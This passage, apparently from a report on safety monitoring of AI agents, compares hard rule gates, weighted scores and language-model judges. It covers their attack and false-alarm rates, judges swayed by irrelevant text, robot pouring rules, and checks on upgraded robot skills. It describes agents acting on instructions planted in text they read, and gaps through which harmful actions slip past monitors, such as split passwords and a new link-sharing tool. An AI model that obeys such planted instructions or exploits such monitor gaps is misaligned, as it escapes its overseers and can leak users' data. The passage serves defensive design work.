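Zabolotnii argues mainly against adding several warning signs into one score. In an example from a software vendor, the system quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A password request has a weight of 0.45, so one detected with 85% probability adds only 0.38, and the message gets through if the other two signs are absent. Hard gates block a message on any single warning. For a weighted sum of yes-or-no signals to always match them, its threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight.

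He tested both approaches on constructed changes to a software project. With the vendor's weights, the score let through 56 of 63 changes that it should have blocked, while the hard gates let through none. But he had written the test cases himself. When another company's model wrote new cases without seeing the gates, the gates let through 35 of 79 bad changes. Some of these were harmless placeholders or outside the gates' job, so a fairer count is 16 of 62. A score with better weights let through the same 35. For instance, both missed passwords split across several lines because no detector covered them, and combining the checks differently would not fix that.

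### Rules or a second model as judge

The email about Leeds gets through because recognising it requires understanding the text. A second language model could read each outgoing message and judge whether it reveals confidential information. Ray distinguishes the two kinds of condition using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Ordinary software can check exactly whether payments to one person have exceeded a daily limit, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judge that can make mistakes.

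Many harms to users, such as privacy leaks and bad advice, leave no trace in the order of an agent's tool calls. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules about tool calls to a set of labelled agent records and flagged only 24% of the unsafe ones, along with 16% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved harms of this kind.

A judge can also take the request into account. Ray gave judges pairs of identical actions, one following an instruction from the user and the other following an instruction in text the agent had read. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in 56%, little better than guessing. *DreamGuard* (2026), a specialised judge trained to predict how risk builds up over a task, intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of long unsafe runs. That figure doesn't measure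 how often it interrupts safe runs.

False alarms are the main drawback. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks with and without a judge. One judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A milder judge blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded. These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones should do better. A more lasting finding is that blocking changes what the agent does next. In a paired comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter judge, but five succeeded only with it. Developers therefore have to test a monitor with a live agent, because recordings can't show how the agent reacts to a blocked call.

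A judge's verdict can also depend on irrelevant text. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard, a widely used text classifier, judges a command that deletes every file differently depending on the surrounding text, although the deletion is irreversible in any context. A rule that matches the command gives the same verdict whatever the surrounding text.

Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches on the airline tasks. The agent completed about the same share of tasks with rules (47.6%) as with a judge (47.2%), but the judge added 347 model calls and lengthened the average conversation from 21 to 37 seconds. With a weaker model as judge, the agent completed only 16% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 32% under the rules. But airline policies suit rules well because most of their clauses concern dates, ticket types and confirmations. A comparison on confidential email would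 probably favour the judge more.

For the office agent, it makes sense to use both the rule and the judge, and to let the judge hold an email but never release one. This follows Zabolotnii's principle that a learned component may reduce an agent's authority but not extend it. The rule holds every external email that follows a marked file, and the judge checks the rest. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of these leaks information, and the judge catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless emails. It would raise about 21 alarms per 1,000 emails, of which one would be real. That may be tolerable if a person can dismiss an alarm in seconds. The company should also test the judge on leaks that the agent missed, since two similar models may well miss the same ones.

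### Robots and new tools

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that the same robot command can have different physical consequences in different states. A monitor for an agent that directs a robot therefore can't judge whether an action is safe from the command alone. For example, a robot can safely pour water onto a houseplant but not onto a laptop. One AgentSpec rule covers 96 hazardous scenarios by stopping the robot from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet. But the robot has to recognise the laptop first, so the monitor again depends on perception. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when it is unsure, which the rule could treat as a reason not to pour. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example when the robot is balancing or carrying a load.

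Both kinds of agent also change more easily than an aircraft. Suppose the company gives its office agent a tool that shares files by link. The agent can now share the salary list with an outsider without sending an email, and the monitor raises no alarm because its property mentions only email. The feared event is still on the list, but the property no longer covers every way it can happen. A better property would cover every tool that can make information available outside the company, and would treat any unlabeled tool as one of these.

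*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar precaution on a simulated robot arm whose skills went through six rounds of upgrades. Before activating a new version, the system checked, among other things, whether the existing safety policies still constrained it and whether the robot could still recover from a failure. When the robot installed every upgrade without these checks, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With the checks, none were, but task success was 67.4% instead of 72.9%. Running the new version in shadow mode revealed 40% of the faulty upgrades that tests in an isolated environment had missed.
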